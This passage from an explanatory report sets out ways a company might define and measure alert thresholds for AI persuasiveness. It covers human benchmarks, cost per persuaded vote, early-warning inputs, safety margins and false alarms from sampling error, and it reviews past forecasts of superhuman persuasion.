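A company could set its threshold at the level of the best human persuaders. This threshold is easy to understand but expensive to measure. In the debate contest, the researchers paid canvassers £140 an hour, and the coached debaters did about 16 hours of paid research. The researchers estimated that a new human persuader from any of their groups would have less than a 0.1% chance of being more persuasive than AI. AI has therefore already crossed this threshold in text chat, which makes the comparison less useful for measuring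 further progress.

The human standard also depends on the rules of the test. Typing holds people back in text chat, so a threshold based on AI's lead there could cause a false alarm about spoken persuasion. Such a threshold can also miss danger, since a model less persuasive than an expert could still do great harm if it spoke to millions of people.

Cost per person moved takes account of scale. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that conventional political messages cost $50 per thousand views and persuade one viewer in 2,000, or $100 per persuaded voter. An AI conversation costs $2.64, nearly all of it to find a willing listener, because running the model costs only about five cents. If roughly one conversation in 20 wins a vote, the cost is

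2.64 / 0.05 = $53

per vote. A company could set an alert at, say, half that cost, which a model would reach if it were twice as persuasive.

The estimate assumes that AI works as well outside a survey as in one. If its effect outside were a quarter as large, the cost would be about $211. Cheaper advertising could also trigger the alert without any change in the model. And cost per vote is a poor measure of fraud, because a scammer may be willing to spend thousands of dollars to find one victim with large savings.

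Testing a model on hard-to-persuade people can still be useful after average scores level off. A company might recruit people whose views didn't change when they talked to its previous model. If one person in five qualifies, it has to screen five times as many people as it needs. Some of those selected will have kept their views by chance, however, and will change them more next time whichever model they talk to, so the new model could be mistaken for a breakthrough. The company can avoid this by randomly assigning the selected people to the old model or the new one. It could also miss a real improvement if the group includes many people who simply ignore the conversation, because no model could persuade them.

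Early-warning inputs are cheaper to measure because researchers don't have to test whether anyone is persuaded. One such input is the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes, which correlated closely with persuasion in the debate contest. But GPT-5.6 was highly persuasive with few claims, so an alert based on claims alone could have missed it. A model that padded its replies with irrelevant facts could also trigger the alert without persuading anyone.

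Another input is how well a model persuades a simulated listener. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that more capable models tended to be more persuasive when each tried to change the vote of the same simulated voter, played by OpenAI's o4-mini. A company can repeat a test like this for every new version of a model, but the evidence on simulated listeners suggests that it would raise many false alarms.

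These inputs are most useful for deciding when to run a new trial with people. A rule that required a new trial only after a tenfold increase in compute would have skipped the GPT-4o update that added 3.5 points. Major changes to post-training should therefore trigger a new trial too.

A safety margin allows for settings that the company hasn't tested. In the *Levers* experiments, the conversations predicted to be most persuasive had an effect of 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. If a company worried about an effect of 20 points had tested only ordinary conversations, it could subtract that 6.5-point difference and set its alert at 13.5. AI in the debate contest would already have exceeded this. That might be a false alarm, because the contest already used the strategy known to work best, so part of the margin would count that advantage twice. Differences between text experiments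 also provide little evidence of how much to allow for video, large sums of money or a relationship lasting months.

Sampling error causes false alarms even when the test is otherwise sound. Suppose the threshold is 15 points, and a company tests ten models that each have a true effect of 13.9 points, with a margin of error of 1.5 points. There is a 54% chance that at least one will score above the threshold. Lowering the alert to 13 points would catch nearly every model with a true effect of 15, but about 88% of models at 13.9 would trigger it too. That many false alarms may be acceptable if an alert only leads to a larger trial. If an alert delays a release, the company will have a strong incentive to raise the threshold.

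### Past forecasts of superhuman persuasion

In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". According to Smartprix's *Sam Altman Expresses Concerns About AI's Superhuman Persuasion Abilities*, Altman added that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes".

The first part of the forecast, that AI would become superhuman at persuasion, looks right for text conversation, where AI had beaten elite debaters and professional canvassers by 2026. But the forecast gave no date, format or measure of success, and on OpenAI's own test with Reddit arguments, no model had clearly reached the company's standard for superhuman persuasion by January 2025. Checking the words "well before" also requires agreement on when AI becomes superhuman at general intelligence. The forecast also mentioned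 strange outcomes, but the 2026 midterm elections showed no obvious sign of mass persuasion by AI.

The *Levers* paper made a more specific prediction in 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues reasoned that if information is what persuades people, AI could surpass even elite human persuaders, because it can produce so much information almost instantly. Within a year, the debate contest supported both the prediction and the reason for it. Several of the same researchers ran the contest, so it is a less independent check, but they specified its main comparisons in advance.

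The forecast for single messages has also held up so far. The best-fitting curve in that study predicted that a model ten times the size of the leading ones would gain less than one point. In the later *Levers* experiments, messages by GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 scored within about a point of each other, although GPT-4.5 had used roughly five times as much compute. These scores come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough. But a forecaster who relied on that curve would not have expected AI to beat champion debaters in conversation soon afterward.
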